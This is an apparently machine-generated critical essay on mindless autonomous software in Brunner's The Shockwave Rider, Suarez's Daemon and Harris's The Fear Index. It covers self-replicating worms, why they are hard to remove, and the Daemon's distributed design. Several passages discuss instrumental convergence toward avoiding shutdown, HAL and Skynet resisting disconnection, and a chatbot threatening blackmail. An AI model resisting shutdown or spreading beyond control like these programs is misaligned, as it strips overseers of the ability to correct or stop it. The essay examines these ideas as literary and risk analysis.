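# Mindless autonomous software in fiction, from The Shockwave Rider to Daemon and The Fear Index

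## Which novels are these, and what counts as a villain in them?

Most of the famous dangerous computers in science fiction have minds, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in the *Terminator* films. In a smaller group of novels, the harm comes from software that looks more like a mechanism, such as a program that copies itself, waits for a signal or trades shares. Three of the best-known novels of this kind are John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), with its sequel *Freedom™* (2010), and Robert Harris's *The Fear Index* (2011).

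*The Shockwave Rider* is set in an early twenty-first-century United States dominated by computer networks. Nick Haflinger, a gifted programmer, has fled a secret government school named Tarnover and lives under a series of false identities, which he enters into the network from an ordinary telephone. Government agents recapture him, but he escapes again and releases a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through the network and makes the government's hidden files public. Computer scientists later adopted the shorter word "worm" for any program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network.

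Suarez, a software consultant, first published *Daemon* himself, under his own name spelled backwards. In the novel, Matthew Sobol, a designer of online games, dies of brain cancer, and programs he wrote beforehand detect his obituary on the internet and begin to act. They kill two programmers who had unwittingly helped to build them, take over companies and recruit people. Together the programs are called the Daemon; in computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts when a set condition occurs. In *Freedom™* the recruits communicate over a closed network they call the darknet, build communities of their own and fight corporations and their private soldiers.

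*The Fear Index* takes place over roughly one day, 6 May 2010, the date of the real Flash Crash, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist who once worked at CERN, runs a hedge fund in Geneva whose self-learning program, VIXAL-4, trades on signs of fear in the markets. A stranger attacks Hoffmann at home, he finds that somebody has been impersonating him, and VIXAL-4 takes on risks that alarm his staff.

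### Four things that "mindless" runs together

Readers disagree about what kind of thing these programs are. Kirkus Reviews' critic took *The Fear Index* to be about machines becoming conscious, or about humans becoming paranoid over whether machines can. But a person who calls a program mindless may mean any of four things: that it isn't conscious, that it doesn't understand, that it has no goal, or that it doesn't intend harm.

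A conscious being has experiences, so it feels like something to be that being. A being that understands knows what its words and actions are about, so it can notice when an instruction no longer makes sense. A machine has a goal, in the thin sense that matters for machines, if it acts to bring about a particular outcome and corrects course when something interferes. To intend harm, an agent must also foresee the harm and choose it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

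A thermostat can do harm in pursuit of its goal even though neither it nor its owner means any. Its owner sets it to 20 degrees, and it switches the boiler on when the air around it is colder than that and off when it is warmer. That is a goal in the thin sense, and nobody supposes that the thermostat feels the cold or knows what a room is. But if the owner has hung it beside a draughty door, in a house where a baby sleeps in a small room upstairs, the reading may stick at 17. The boiler then runs all night, and the baby's room becomes dangerously hot.

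Some people would object to the word "goal" here, and specialists disagree about it too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one participant's view that AI has no goals of its own and that harm comes from human values "imprinted into the model". Another participant thought this idea of agency was far too human, and was content to say that a system pursues a goal if it can act outside anybody's intention and do damage, even if the goal arose differently from a person's. Much of this disagreement is about the word. The second expert's broader sense is more useful for fiction, because any program that drives a plot has a goal in that sense, and the interesting question is what else it has. Mindless software is a program that acts without consciousness or understanding, though it may pursue a goal.

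Writers on AI risk insist most on separating a system's goal from any wish to harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes this distinction when discussing instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different final goals will tend towards the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. The paper adds that this is not a claim about malice, and that a system need not "want" power or "fear" being switched off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) borrows an image from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which the person in charge of a hydroelectric scheme floods an anthill without hating ants. That person lacks ill will, but is conscious, understands dams and may well know about the ants. The thermostat is a better model for a novel about mindless software because it also lacks consciousness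 and understanding.

### The complaint against the villain

Villain framing means attributing the harm in a story to a person or machine that intended it. Critics say this leads people to look for malice, or for the moment when a machine becomes conscious, although software can do harm without either.

In her essay *AI, the Shadow Prince*, Maria Alejandra Parra-Orlandoni (2026) argues that the popular myths about AI, from *I, Robot* to *The Terminator*, "pivot on consciousness" and keep people occupied with what AI is when they should be watching what it does. She worries about a gradual and rather dull process in which judges use software to assess the risk that a defendant poses, teachers use it to grade, and lenders use it to allocate credit, each handing over a little authority because it is easier. She compares the result to Machiavelli's warning about a prince who relies on a clever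 minister until the minister governs. The software doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. She even holds that an unconscious ruler ought to frighten people more than a conscious one, because people can bargain with a being that has fears and desires but not with an optimisation procedure.

The objection dates back to at least 2016, when *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* distinguished the "malevolent" AI of the blockbusters from the "indifferent" AI that concerns scholars. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts systems that simply pursue their goals with ones that bear humans ill will "like a fictional villain". In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology, says that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to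 picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

It is harder to establish how much of this comes from fiction. Scientific American mentions a University of Texas survey in which entertainment strongly shaped people's views of AI. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that because history holds few examples of technology threatening the end of the world, experts and ordinary citizens alike rely on the examples that come to mind, many of them fictional. Both points concern fiction in general. They make it plausible that stories teach people to expect malice, but they don't show that villains in particular are responsible.

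An Effective Altruism Forum user called skluug defends fiction against its critics, who skluug thinks have misremembered the films. In the first *Terminator*, a character explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. HAL turns on the crew of his spaceship because they talk of disconnecting him, which he thinks would endanger the mission. These machines act on the kind of reasoning about intermediate goals that the critics accuse Hollywood of leaving out, rather than on hatred. skluug grants that other fictional machines do hate humanity, and cites AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, as an extreme case.

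The reply works well against the charge of malice, but much less well against the charge about waking up, because in the passage skluug quotes from the second film, Skynet "becomes self aware" and the war follows from that. Audiences may also remember a film differently from its script. According to *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, many people who work on AI risk dislike the *Terminator* comparison because popular culture treats Skynet as malicious rather than amoral, and that could be true even if the whole script supported skluug. Parra-Orlandoni illustrates unconscious harm with the *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon", in which two planets fight their war entirely by computer simulation and the citizens whom the computer counts as dead walk into real disintegration chambers. So the complaint applies to a habit of storytellers, not to fiction in general.

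Parra-Orlandoni fears that audiences will look for a culprit with a mind and miss the harm. Some critics worry about almost the reverse. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2024) faults people who read fiction literally, blame machines as if they had agency of their own, and so avoid facing the AI industry's responsibility for the environmental and social damage it causes. *We're talking about AI all wrong* (Sanguinetti, 2026) likewise objects to portraying the technology as an autonomous, alien force when humans guide it. These worries are compatible, partly because people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. A company may be answerable for pollution it never wanted, and a story about that company would have no villain in the sense used here.

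The novelist L. R. Lam remarked in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that writers often show "one inventor of an AI", whereas real science is far more collaborative. The observation fits all three books closely, since Haflinger, Sobol and Hoffmann are each a lone genius who created the decisive program. A single inventor puts a person at the center of the plot and gives the reader someone to blame, which makes it harder to tell a story in which nobody meant the damage.

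### Three questions for each book

The distinctions above yield three questions to put to each novel:

- Does the program have a mind?
- Does the harm trace to someone's intention?
- Does the program ever do what its author did not want?

Evidence that a program has a mind must come from signs of consciousness or understanding in what it does, not from what frightened characters believe about it. Having a goal doesn't count, since a thermostat has one. Understanding is easier to look for than consciousness. A program shows some sign of it by coping sensibly with a situation its programmer didn't plan for, but not by running through prepared responses, however well prepared they are.

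A program's intending author is the person whose purposes it carries out, whether that person is alive, dead or in hiding. This may not be the programmer, since a thief can use someone else's code for his own ends. Here, a villain is an intending author who meant the harm, even if he believes he is doing good and the reader sides with him. Someone who wrecks an economy because he thinks people will be better off afterwards still intends the wreckage, as a means to that end.

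Where there is no such person and the program itself intends nothing, the harm is an unintended failure, meaning that none of the program's makers or users wanted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a small case. An early version of a leading chatbot sometimes produced threats, and one user reported a message in which it claimed that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. A film villain could say the same thing, but the report treats the message as output that no one intended, and a program's words are poor evidence of a purpose behind them.

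Knowing whether a program has a mind and whether its maker intended harm may not settle who the villain is, so it also matters whether the program departs from its maker's wishes. If the maker planned the harm, the program's mindlessness makes little difference to the story. A program that always does what its maker wished is the maker's tool, even if the maker is absent or dead. If a householder rigs a spring gun to his door and it shoots a burglar while he is abroad, he shot the burglar. Reviews and publicity for *Daemon* and *Freedom™* likewise treat a human as the villain. Kirkus Reviews compared Sobol's programs in *Daemon* to wills and trusts, calling them the modern way for the dead to carry out their wishes. The publisher's synopsis on Daniel Suarez's website presents "a killer from beyond the grave". Publishers Weekly called the program in *Daemon* "Sobol's weapon", and its review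 of *Freedom™* described a "mad-genius" who launched a war on humanity.

A program can be "out of control" because nobody is able to stop it now or because nobody chose what it would do. In the first sense, the program in Suarez's *Daemon* (2009) can be both "running without human control" and "designed to dismantle society", as a library catalogue entry describes it. Suarez described dangers of each kind in a 2008 talk for the Long Now Foundation, *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality*. By the foundation's summary, he warned that automated programs could let a few people run the lives of everyone else. He also warned of a worse case, in which the only person who knows the password to a company's program dies and the program carries on with nobody in charge. The first danger is tyranny by the people who control the software, and the second is closer to a thermostat that keeps the heating on because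 it sits by a draughty door. A reader can tell which of them a novel depicts only by comparing what the program goes on to do with what its maker wanted.

A program can depart from its author's wishes even while following his instructions to the letter, as *AI Fables* observes of the djinni and golems in old tales, which do exactly what they are told. Surprising the author is not in itself a departure, since a designer may build a self-learning trading program precisely so that it will buy shares he would never have picked. When the author is dead, his wishes have to be inferred from what he arranged while he was alive, and a sufficiently clever author may have arranged for the surprises too.

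## Whose purpose does the tapeworm serve in The Shockwave Rider?

Nick Haflinger is alive while his programs run and explains them at length, so readers of *The Shockwave Rider* don't have to guess what he wants, as they would if he were dead. But he writes only three of the six worms that matter to the plot. A vengeful company man, a small Californian town and the American military are behind the others.

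### How Brunner's worms work

The worms run in a continental data-net that citizens reach through their home telephones. In *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), Brunner had put a single supercomputer, Shalmaneser, at the center of corporate decisions. Johnson, who presents a podcast on classic science fiction, points out that *The Shockwave Rider* instead spreads the computing across many connected machines, a model that owes something to ARPANET, the US Defense Department's early network. No single machine in such a net could plausibly become conscious and take charge.

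The data-net contains everybody's records. Money, electricity and reputation all depend on database entries, and anyone who can alter the entries can ruin a stranger or become a new person. Haflinger makes himself new identities with a stolen access code, of a type the government reserves for privileged people who want to live unwatched. He was trained at Tarnover. Fletcher Vredenburgh explains in Black Gate's *Disasterville U.S.A* that the school aims to produce people who can keep their balance amid overwhelming change, and then to use them as weapons in a "brain race" between the great powers.

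Brunner modeled the worm on the parasite. A real tapeworm has a head and a long chain of segments, each of which can produce more worms. His data-net tapeworm has a head followed by segments of code, each of which acts on a database or another system. The head seems to do the travelling. When part of Haflinger's last worm disappears, a duplicate head collects spare copies of the missing segments from other machines and restores them.

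A worm's author assembles it from segments that he picks himself or steals from someone else's worm. The same structure can carry code that cuts off a household's power or code that keeps the government from listening in on a telephone line, so how harmful a worm is depends on what code its author puts in it and what he targets.

### A grudge and a telephone line

Haflinger is living as the minister of a revivalist church when he has to deal with his first worm. He insults and curses Fluckner, a representative of Anti-Trauma Inc., which claims to "normalise" troubled children by something close to forcible deprogramming. Fluckner takes revenge by releasing a worm to cancel the church's utility services. *Full record for worm n*, a file of early uses of the word with notes on what the *Oxford English Dictionary* still needs, includes the passage. Haflinger recognizes "one of the oldest tricks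 in the store" and guesses that Fluckner has put a "denunciation group" from a major corporation at the worm's head. The worm moves from one junction of the net to another whenever somebody keys in Haflinger's credit code.

The program doesn't need to know what a church is or why Fluckner hates its minister. When the code comes up, the worm moves on and does its work. Haflinger's guess about the stolen head also implies that large companies keep denunciation code on hand, so Fluckner has only put an ordinary business tool to private use.

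Haflinger responds in self-defence with a second worm, whose only function is to destroy Fluckner's. Both programs do what they were written to do, but he still loses the identity. Brunner summarized the plot in 1988 for the Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, saying that Haflinger's cover in the church "is blown" and that he then sets up as a lifestyle consultant.

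The next worm protects callers to Hearing Aid, a telephone service that anyone in the country can ring to confess, rage or weep. Its operators promise that nobody else, including the government, will hear the calls. The service is based in Precipice, a town in a part of California hit by a great earthquake, where the authorities pay residents to do without modern services. Precipice uses the worm to stop federal computers from monitoring the calls. The worm lies dormant until somebody tampers with it, and then it scrambles traffic on the net.

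The Hearing Aid worm in effect works as a threat to scramble data, but the authorities could attack it anyway if they had good backups, because they could then restore what they had lost. While working for the corporation Ground to Space Industries, Haflinger noticed enormous backups of data, which he took as a sign that somebody was preparing for a major outage. So he replaces the worm with a "replicating phage", named after the viruses that infect bacteria.

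The military already has its own phage. Staff at Electric Skillet, a secret weapons and defence installation, built it to shut down the net if an enemy ever occupied the country. In a speech reproduced in *electric skillet* (2010), a blog post about computer security in Brunner's fiction, Haflinger explains that they expect the shutdown to take thirty seconds, though the estimate is never tested because no enemy arrives.

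### Can a worm be impossible to remove?

Haflinger's phage supposedly cannot be removed without dismantling the whole network. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a single surviving copy could reinfect every machine. Suppose the net has 1,000 machines, all infected, and a purge clears 999 of them. If every copy makes one more each hour, and each new copy lands on a clean machine, the worm is on two machines after one hour, four after two hours and 512 after nine. A tenth doubling would exceed 1,000, so the worm is back on every machine in about ten hours.

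A worm that doubles every hour from *s* surviving copies needs log₂(1,000/*s*) hours to fill a net of 1,000 machines, which comes to 9.97 hours for one survivor and 6.64 for ten. A purge that leaves a tenth as many copies therefore gains the authorities only 3.3 hours. The formula underestimates the time, because towards the end many new copies would land on machines that already have one. If we allow for this by assuming that the ratio of infected to clean machines doubles each hour, a worm starting from one copy holds half the net after ten hours and needs about twenty to reach 999 machines.

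A purge can also easily miss a copy. If it has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding on each of 1,000 machines, the chance that it succeeds on all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

But all this assumes that a clean machine can catch the worm again. If engineers also close the gap through which it entered, surviving copies cannot spread, and the engineers can clean the net one machine at a time. They could also switch off every machine at once, clean them all and restart, which would take the network down for only a day. Or they could send a hunter after the phage, as Haflinger did with Fluckner's worm. Haflinger reckons that worms like Fluckner's die within days or weeks.

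Haflinger's phages partly protect against piecemeal cleaning because they activate when somebody interferes with them. Anyone willing to accept the resulting damage to the net could still attack them. The builders of the Electric Skillet worm had already decided that the country should lose the net rather than let a conqueror use it. To protect Hearing Aid, Haflinger is betting that the same government won't sacrifice the net to listen to strangers crying on the telephone.

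Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had built a plot on reinfection five years earlier, in the short story "The Scarred Man". In it, two employees of a computer company write a program that makes a computer dial random telephone numbers and hang up if a human answers. If a computer of the same model answers, the program copies itself into that machine. It takes a few seconds of running time at random intervals and charges them to whichever customer's account is open, so everyone blames the hardware. One of the pair calculates that it will reach half the company's computers in North America in five months. They call the program VIRUS, leave their jobs and sell the cure, VACCINE, for enormous fees. Their customers keep coming back because computers that have been cleaned are eventually reinfected by calls from ones that haven't.

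The program gets the two men the money they want. They get into trouble because one betrays the other to the company, whose hired killers come after both of them.

There is good evidence that Benford wrote about a computer virus before Brunner did. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, quotes the VIRUS passage from the May 1970 issue of *Venture*, with page numbers. Brunner's debt to Benford is less certain. In a 1999 afterword, *The Scarred Man Returns*, Benford writes that Brunner and David Gerrold "picked up on the basic idea" for novels a few years later. Black Gate's reviewer mentions a "fearful conversation" between Benford and Brunner about military research and computer viruses. Benford has an interest in being credited and the review gives no source, though the two accounts are consistent. Benford also recalls trying the idea himself with a few harmless lines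 of code at the Livermore laboratory.

### The last worm

Paul Freeman, who interrogates Haflinger at Tarnover after his recapture, gradually comes to side with him and gives him access to the network. Haflinger uses it to escape with Kate Lilleberg, the woman who first sheltered him. They travel the country for months, helped by academics who sympathize with Precipice, while he prepares a worm to end official secrecy.

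Haflinger explains that most tapeworms multiply only when somebody interferes with them, which he compares to fertilization. His new one is "parthenogenetic", meaning that it reproduces without interference. It adds segments automatically as it reaches parts of the net he hadn't known about, and he admits that by now "I don't know exactly what there is in the worm". He also promises that it has "built-in limits" and won't grow until it clogs the net. Programmers who wrote real worms later had trouble keeping them within such limits.

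Once active, the worm opens the government's hidden files to anyone on the network. They cover experiments that produced crippled children, corporate bribes and the crimes of high officials. It also sends the full details of a crime to the people it hurt most. The worm's second task is to run the economy by stopping illegal income, freezing criminals' accounts and directing credit to people in need, paying them by their roles in society rather than their connections. This part takes full effect only if the public approves it in a plebiscite held over the same network.

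Plot summaries generally describe the worm as destroying all secrecy, but Goldman (1978), in *John Brunner's Dystopias*, one of the earliest scholarly essays on the novel, describes it as releasing only "selected" secret material, because Haflinger won't decide alone whether people can be trusted to know everything. If he publishes only a selection, he keeps control over what the public learns and becomes a kind of censor, however good his choices are. Goldman also notes that Brunner complained to reviewers that the American edition had been severely mutilated, so British readers may have had a fuller account.

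On either reading the worm does what its author wanted, which is surprising given the tasks he sets it. To notify the victims of a crime, it has to recognize the crime in a file, work out who suffered and find them. To freeze criminals' accounts, it has to distinguish a bribe from a consultancy fee. A person would need judgement for this work, and software without it would soon freeze some innocent people's money.

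In a speech that Black Gate's reviewer quotes, Haflinger says that a wise man can "make a right judgment in an unprecedented situation", which a merely clever one cannot. In a program, that ability would be a sign of understanding, and a worm that enters files its author never knew existed would often need it. Either Haflinger has built something wiser than he claims, or he has foreseen far more than anyone could. Brunner shows no sign of intending the worm to be wise. Its repairs and breeding are prepared routines, and no character treats it as a mind. Yet the disasters one might expect from a powerful program that understands nothing don't happen.

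### Where Brunner puts the blame

In Brunner's view, computers don't act out of malice. He told the Los Angeles Times that they are neither employees nor slaves but machines, which "will stick with what they were told to do" even after the owner has forgotten the instruction. He said his villains were the people who had landed everyone else with the computer mess, most of them out of "sheer greed crossed with ignorance". People can knowingly do harm out of greed but not out of ignorance, so even in Brunner's summary the culprits only partly intended what happened.

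Brunner is less forgiving in the novel, as a comparison with its main source shows. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) argued that people become mentally disoriented when society changes faster than they can adapt. Brunner took his title from it and told Toffler about the novel before writing it, according to Toffler's comment on Open Road Media's *The Shockwave Rider* page. Mayer, in *Shockwave Rider*, calls Toffler's book the novel's "template", and Miller (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (20)*, describes the novel as "a sort of Toffler fanfic".

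Rapid change can do harm without anyone being to blame, but Brunner includes culprits. In his America, the authorities exploit the dislocation, politicians collude with corporations, and officials suppress a study suggesting that somebody is steering the collapse. As Vredenburgh puts the argument, a restless population is easier to control. Haflinger gives the moral basis for blaming them when he says that absolute evil, if it exists, consists in "treating another human being as a thing". Only a person can be guilty of that, as people at Tarnover are.

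Goldman finds no "Satanic figures" in *The Sheep Look Up* (1972), Brunner's earlier novel about pollution, where the businessmen and politicians are fools and much of the responsibility lies with everyone who stood by. *The Shockwave Rider*, published three years later, gives the public far more to hate.

Spider Robinson, reviewing the novel in *Galaxy* in June 1975, called its message "incisive and timely" but thought that the story limped and that many of the characters, including the main antagonists, were "cut from cardboard". Gerald Jonas was harsher in the *New York Times Book Review* that July, but he objected to Brunner's arbitrary social details, which he thought brought down the whole invented world. Robinson's point has some force. Ralph Hartz, the official to whom Freeman reports, serves entrenched interests in Washington, which discard him when Haflinger escapes.

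Freeman is the exception. He spends much of the novel defending the system to Haflinger, who is strapped in a chair, and he changes his mind because he loses the argument. His change of mind supports Parra-Orlandoni's point about bargaining, since Haflinger could never have persuaded the Electric Skillet worm to stop.

Each worm in *The Shockwave Rider* serves somebody's purpose. Fluckner's serves his spite, the military's serves a plan for war, and Precipice's serves a promise to its callers. Of the three that Haflinger writes, the first protects him, the second protects his friends, and the third carries out his idea of a just society. This complicates the novel's answer to the complaint about fictional machines, even though its software has no mind or malice and the wickedness belongs to institutions.

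Readers learn to fear or welcome a worm according to its owner. Miller defines Brunner's worm as a rogue program "inimical to a computer system", and the definition in *Full record for worm n* begins with sabotage. Neither definition fits the worm that guards Hearing Aid. Haflinger's last worm has the most alarming properties of any program in the novel. It breeds without a trigger, reaches everywhere, resists removal and contains things that its author can't list. Fluckner's worm is a nuisance by comparison, yet it is the threat and Haflinger's is the rescue, entirely because of the men behind them.

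Brunner judged real software in much the same way. After Robert Morris's worm disabled about 6,000 computers in November 1988, Brunner told the Los Angeles Times that it is a public service to remind "our lords and masters" how fragile a computerized society is, and he didn't consider Morris a blackguard.

Even the worm's enemies treat its author as the real danger. Once the secrets are out, the government sends a single aircraft to drop a nuclear bomb on Precipice rather than attacking the net. Hearing Aid warns Haflinger, who breaks into the military's computers and forges a counter-order, and the plane never reaches the town. The military system carries out his order as readily as the officials' because it can check only whether an order has the right form.

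### Who gave Haflinger the right?

Haflinger counts as a villain too, however much the reader sides with him. He intends to expose particular officials and take away their money and power. They may well deserve it, but he has chosen to ruin them, and the worm shares none of the blame because it has no mind.

A defence of him would begin with the state's conduct. It runs secret experiments on children, conceals them and hunts the people who find out, so he has no honest court or ministry to turn to. Citizens can't vote on crimes that nobody has told them about, so some disclosure has to come before any vote. Goldman points out that in Brunner's America, a person's security clearance decides what he may know, much as caste would, and people stop confiding in one another because they suspect that every success comes from privileged information. Opening the files is then a declaration that ordinary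 people can be trusted.

That argument might justify publishing evidence of crimes, but it doesn't justify a program that takes over the banking system, or having one man with stolen codes and a gift for programming design it. Haflinger also uses a phage to protect the secrets of Hearing Aid's callers and a tapeworm to publish the secrets of officials. It is reasonable to treat private troubles differently from public crimes, but he alone decides which secrets are which, and the public can't check his decisions.

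Brunner replies with the plebiscite, which puts two propositions to all Americans. The first is that the planet is rich, that poverty and hunger are unworthy of it, and that people must abolish them because they can. The second is that the species is civilized, so nobody may gain illicit advantage from the fact that "we together know more than one of us can know". Goldman credits Haflinger with leaving the final step to everyone else, unlike the heroes of Brunner's earlier dystopias. If people refuse, Goldman concludes, free access to all information would be too dangerous and society is better off as it is.

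The vote does give the new economic order a source of authority other than its author, Haflinger. It can't do the same for the disclosure, because no result will make the secrets secret again. Haflinger also wrote the propositions. Each one joins a premise that few would deny to a duty that supposedly follows, so a voter who wants to abolish poverty, but not by giving a self-breeding program control of everyone's bank account, has no way to say so. The votes are counted on the network that the worm occupies, and nobody independent checks the count.

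Vredenburgh, in Black Gate, finds the ending "impossibly happy and upbeat". Goldman finds it unresolved, with humanity "at the crossroads", and he is right about the facts, because Brunner never gives the result of the vote. A no vote would be awkward for Haflinger's defenders, because by his own account the worm can't be killed as long as the net exists. The program would still be in Americans' banks and government offices, and they would have only Haflinger's word that it would leave their money alone.

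## How does the Daemon act without understanding anything?

Nick Haflinger is alive to look after his worms, and can forge an order to turn back a plane sent to bomb his friends, but Matthew Sobol dies before most of his program starts to run. Nobody can tell the Daemon that circumstances have changed, so it has to detect when to act and whether an action has worked. It does this for more than a year, against the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), although Suarez insists that it understands nothing.

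The reviewer Warwick quotes a passage from the novel that describes the Daemon as narrow AI, "not a thinking, talking, sentient machine". Narrow AI does particular tasks well but has no general intelligence. The Daemon consists of rules that search for recognizable patterns or events. In a 2011 interview with Frank Rieger for the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Suarez said the Daemon is at heart "a logic tree", though a complex one spread over many machines.

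A logic tree is a branching set of conditions with an instruction attached to each. A company's recorded phone menu is a small one. If the caller presses 1, it plays the billing options, and if the caller presses 2, it rings the repair desk. The menu gets most callers to the right place without understanding what a bill is.

The Daemon's tree serves three goals: infecting company networks, acquiring human followers the Daemon finds through consumer data and social networks, and managing those followers so that they complete tasks. For each task, it offers a reward or makes a threat, then scans several public news feeds for signs that somebody has done the job. Suarez told Rieger that "in no case" does the Daemon understand the events it monitors.

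### From the obituary to the first recruits

Sobol, the chief technology officer of the games company Cyberstorm Entertainment, dies at 34. The Daemon could recognize news of his death by his name and a few words that usually accompany a death. The journalist who writes his obituary has no idea that it will activate the program.

A false obituary would have triggered the Daemon just as well as a true one. Newspapers keep obituaries ready and occasionally publish one too soon. Sobol could guard against this by making the program wait until, say, three of five news sites report his death. If each site has a one per cent chance of carrying a false report, three or more would be wrong together only about once in 100,000 cases. That figure assumes the sites make mistakes independently, but news sites copy one another.

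The Daemon next moves Sobol's money to foreign banks. Natalie Philips, the NSA cryptographer who comes to lead the investigation, explains that tens of millions of dollars left his accounts immediately after his death, along with money he had borrowed in his last months. The software only has to detect that his obituary has appeared, because Sobol arranged the loans while he was alive and the banks' computers accept transfer orders that carry the right credentials.

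After news of Sobol's death is published, booby traps kill the two programmers, Joseph Pavlos and Chopra Singh. Each trap needs to detect only that someone has come within reach, because Sobol chose the victims and they walk in by themselves.

The FBI soon takes over the case from Peter Sebeck, the local detective. Jon Ross, a hacker and identity thief, works out that a dead man is using software to kill people. The FBI suspects Ross instead, and according to Warwick, its agents disregard his explanation because they can't understand it at all. They want a living culprit, as murder investigators normally should.

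Ross also warns them to stay out of Sobol's mansion. They go in anyway, and its automated defences kill dozens of officers, according to Kevin Carson, a political theorist who reviewed both novels. Roy Merritt, who leads the FBI's hostage rescue team, recognizes the house as a death trap and a decoy, but his superiors order him to secure it. He loses his whole team, gets inside alone and accidentally sets off a bomb that flattens the property. The defences only need to detect that somebody is on the grounds, and would presumably have treated a burglar the same way. The siege looks clever because Sobol guessed before he died that the authorities would insist on storming the house.

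The Daemon recruits its fighters through Sobol's games. Scripts behind a hidden back door in the software pick out players for their skill and for certain personality traits. Brian Gragg, an identity thief, gets in by solving a secret level, in a screening process that can be fatal, and becomes the Daemon's first operative under the name Loki Stormbringer. The software detects what any game detects, such as the moves a player makes and whether he reaches the end. Gragg supplies the ingenuity, and the program can select for it without having any concept of it, just as a machine can mark a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject.

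The Daemon gets money and computers from the companies it infects. In a recording, Sobol tells their executives that his Daemon now runs their systems, that business will go on as usual, and that it will erase the company's data if it detects them contacting the authorities. Software could detect an email to the FBI but could hardly detect a private conversation in a car park, so the Daemon also recruits disgruntled employees at the same companies, who can report what programs on the company's network would miss.

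The Daemon frees Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, by transferring him to minimum security and then releasing him. Here too the staff presumably see paperwork in good order. He later joins in a worldwide assassination of spammers, in which thousands die and spam falls by 80 per cent. The Daemon doesn't need news reports to confirm this result, because a program can count junk mail.

### Who does the understanding?

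Suarez's Daemon specifies a result and leaves its human followers to work out how to reach it. Without this division of labour, Sobol could never have written enough instructions. If a plan depends on twenty events with three possible outcomes each, a program with a separate response for every course the plan might take would need 3²⁰ responses, or about 3.5 billion. A program that only checks whether each job is finished needs twenty checks, and it can reassign any unfinished job.

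The Daemon can carry out a long plan without understanding it if it has enough recruits that some can fail. If each recruit has a 70 per cent chance of completing a job, three recruits who try independently will all fail only 2.7 per cent of the time. A plan with twenty such jobs in a row would still succeed only 58 per cent of the time, but with six recruits trying each job, the figure rises to over 98 per cent.

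The checking is the weak point, because a program that matches reports against conditions can't distinguish a deed from a false report of it. A recruit with a friend at a newspaper might collect a reward for something that never happened. In the novel, the Daemon's own followers plant false reports in the news that it scans for results. Anji Anderson, a television reporter who has lost her job, becomes an operative and helps to frame Sebeck as the mastermind of a hoax. The press then loses interest in the Daemon. The government learns the truth but still tries to execute Sebeck, to protect the infected companies. It believes that it has succeeded, but the Daemon has arranged for him to survive.

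Publishers' descriptions differ slightly on who reads the news. The blurb of the 2006 edition, reproduced on Goodreads, describes a world in which "the dead can read headlines", while Penguin Random House says that the daemon reads them. Sobol is dead and can't read them, and the program reads only in the sense that a search engine does.

Suarez deals with the problem of false reports by adding more people. He told Rieger that the Daemon relies on its human network as "its eyes and ears", and that the people in it have a stake in the system's survival. Members of the darknet wear glasses that overlay computer-generated information on the physical world. Each member has a rank, on a scale of two hundred levels, that sets his powers, and a reputation score that other members can see. The Daemon determines whether something has succeeded by counting members' votes for and against it.

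Adding up votes takes no understanding, but the result is only as good as the voters. Suarez knew how easily people can rig such systems. In *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (Kuhr, 2015), he complained that masses of "sock puppets", fake accounts controlled by one person, could cheaply drown out reasoned debate online. The darknet is better protected than an open forum because the Daemon vets its members, but they can still vote for their friends. Suarez conceded to Rieger that a real system of this kind would make all sorts of errors, and he cut scenes that showed some of them.

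Sobol foresaw most of what the investigators do, which is the implausible part, and the Daemon carries out the responses he prepared. Interviewers have nevertheless credited the program with the thinking. Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* praises the realism of the novel's phones and networks and also describes "a superbrilliant artificial intelligence". Kuhr called the Daemon a computer virus that "plans and commits crimes". Their reading is understandable, since Ross himself concludes that the Daemon can anticipate the investigators' every move.

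### Why the FBI can't switch it off

One character defines the Daemon as "a narrow AI scripting application distributed over a peer-to-peer network architecture". In a peer-to-peer network, machines exchange data directly with one another rather than through a central server. Sobol chose this arrangement to protect the program's core logic. The Daemon carries on after the bomb destroys his house and the many servers in its basement, because it was never controlled from there.

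Philips asks her colleagues to imagine perhaps thousands of copies of each component, which could rebuild the whole program if the authorities destroyed some percentage of them. That many copies would make the program very hard to destroy. If it had 200 components, each with 1,000 copies on separate machines, and the authorities wiped 99 per cent of all copies at random, the chance of a given component losing every copy would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. There would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one copy of every component survived. With only 100 copies of each, a given component would have a 37 per cent chance of being lost, and the program would almost certainly lose some components.

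Brunner's worm also repairs itself from spare copies. The Daemon is better protected because its separate activities don't depend on one another. Suarez told Rieger that Sobol tried to remove all single points of failure, so that a mistake might be fatal to one process or one human follower without affecting the rest.

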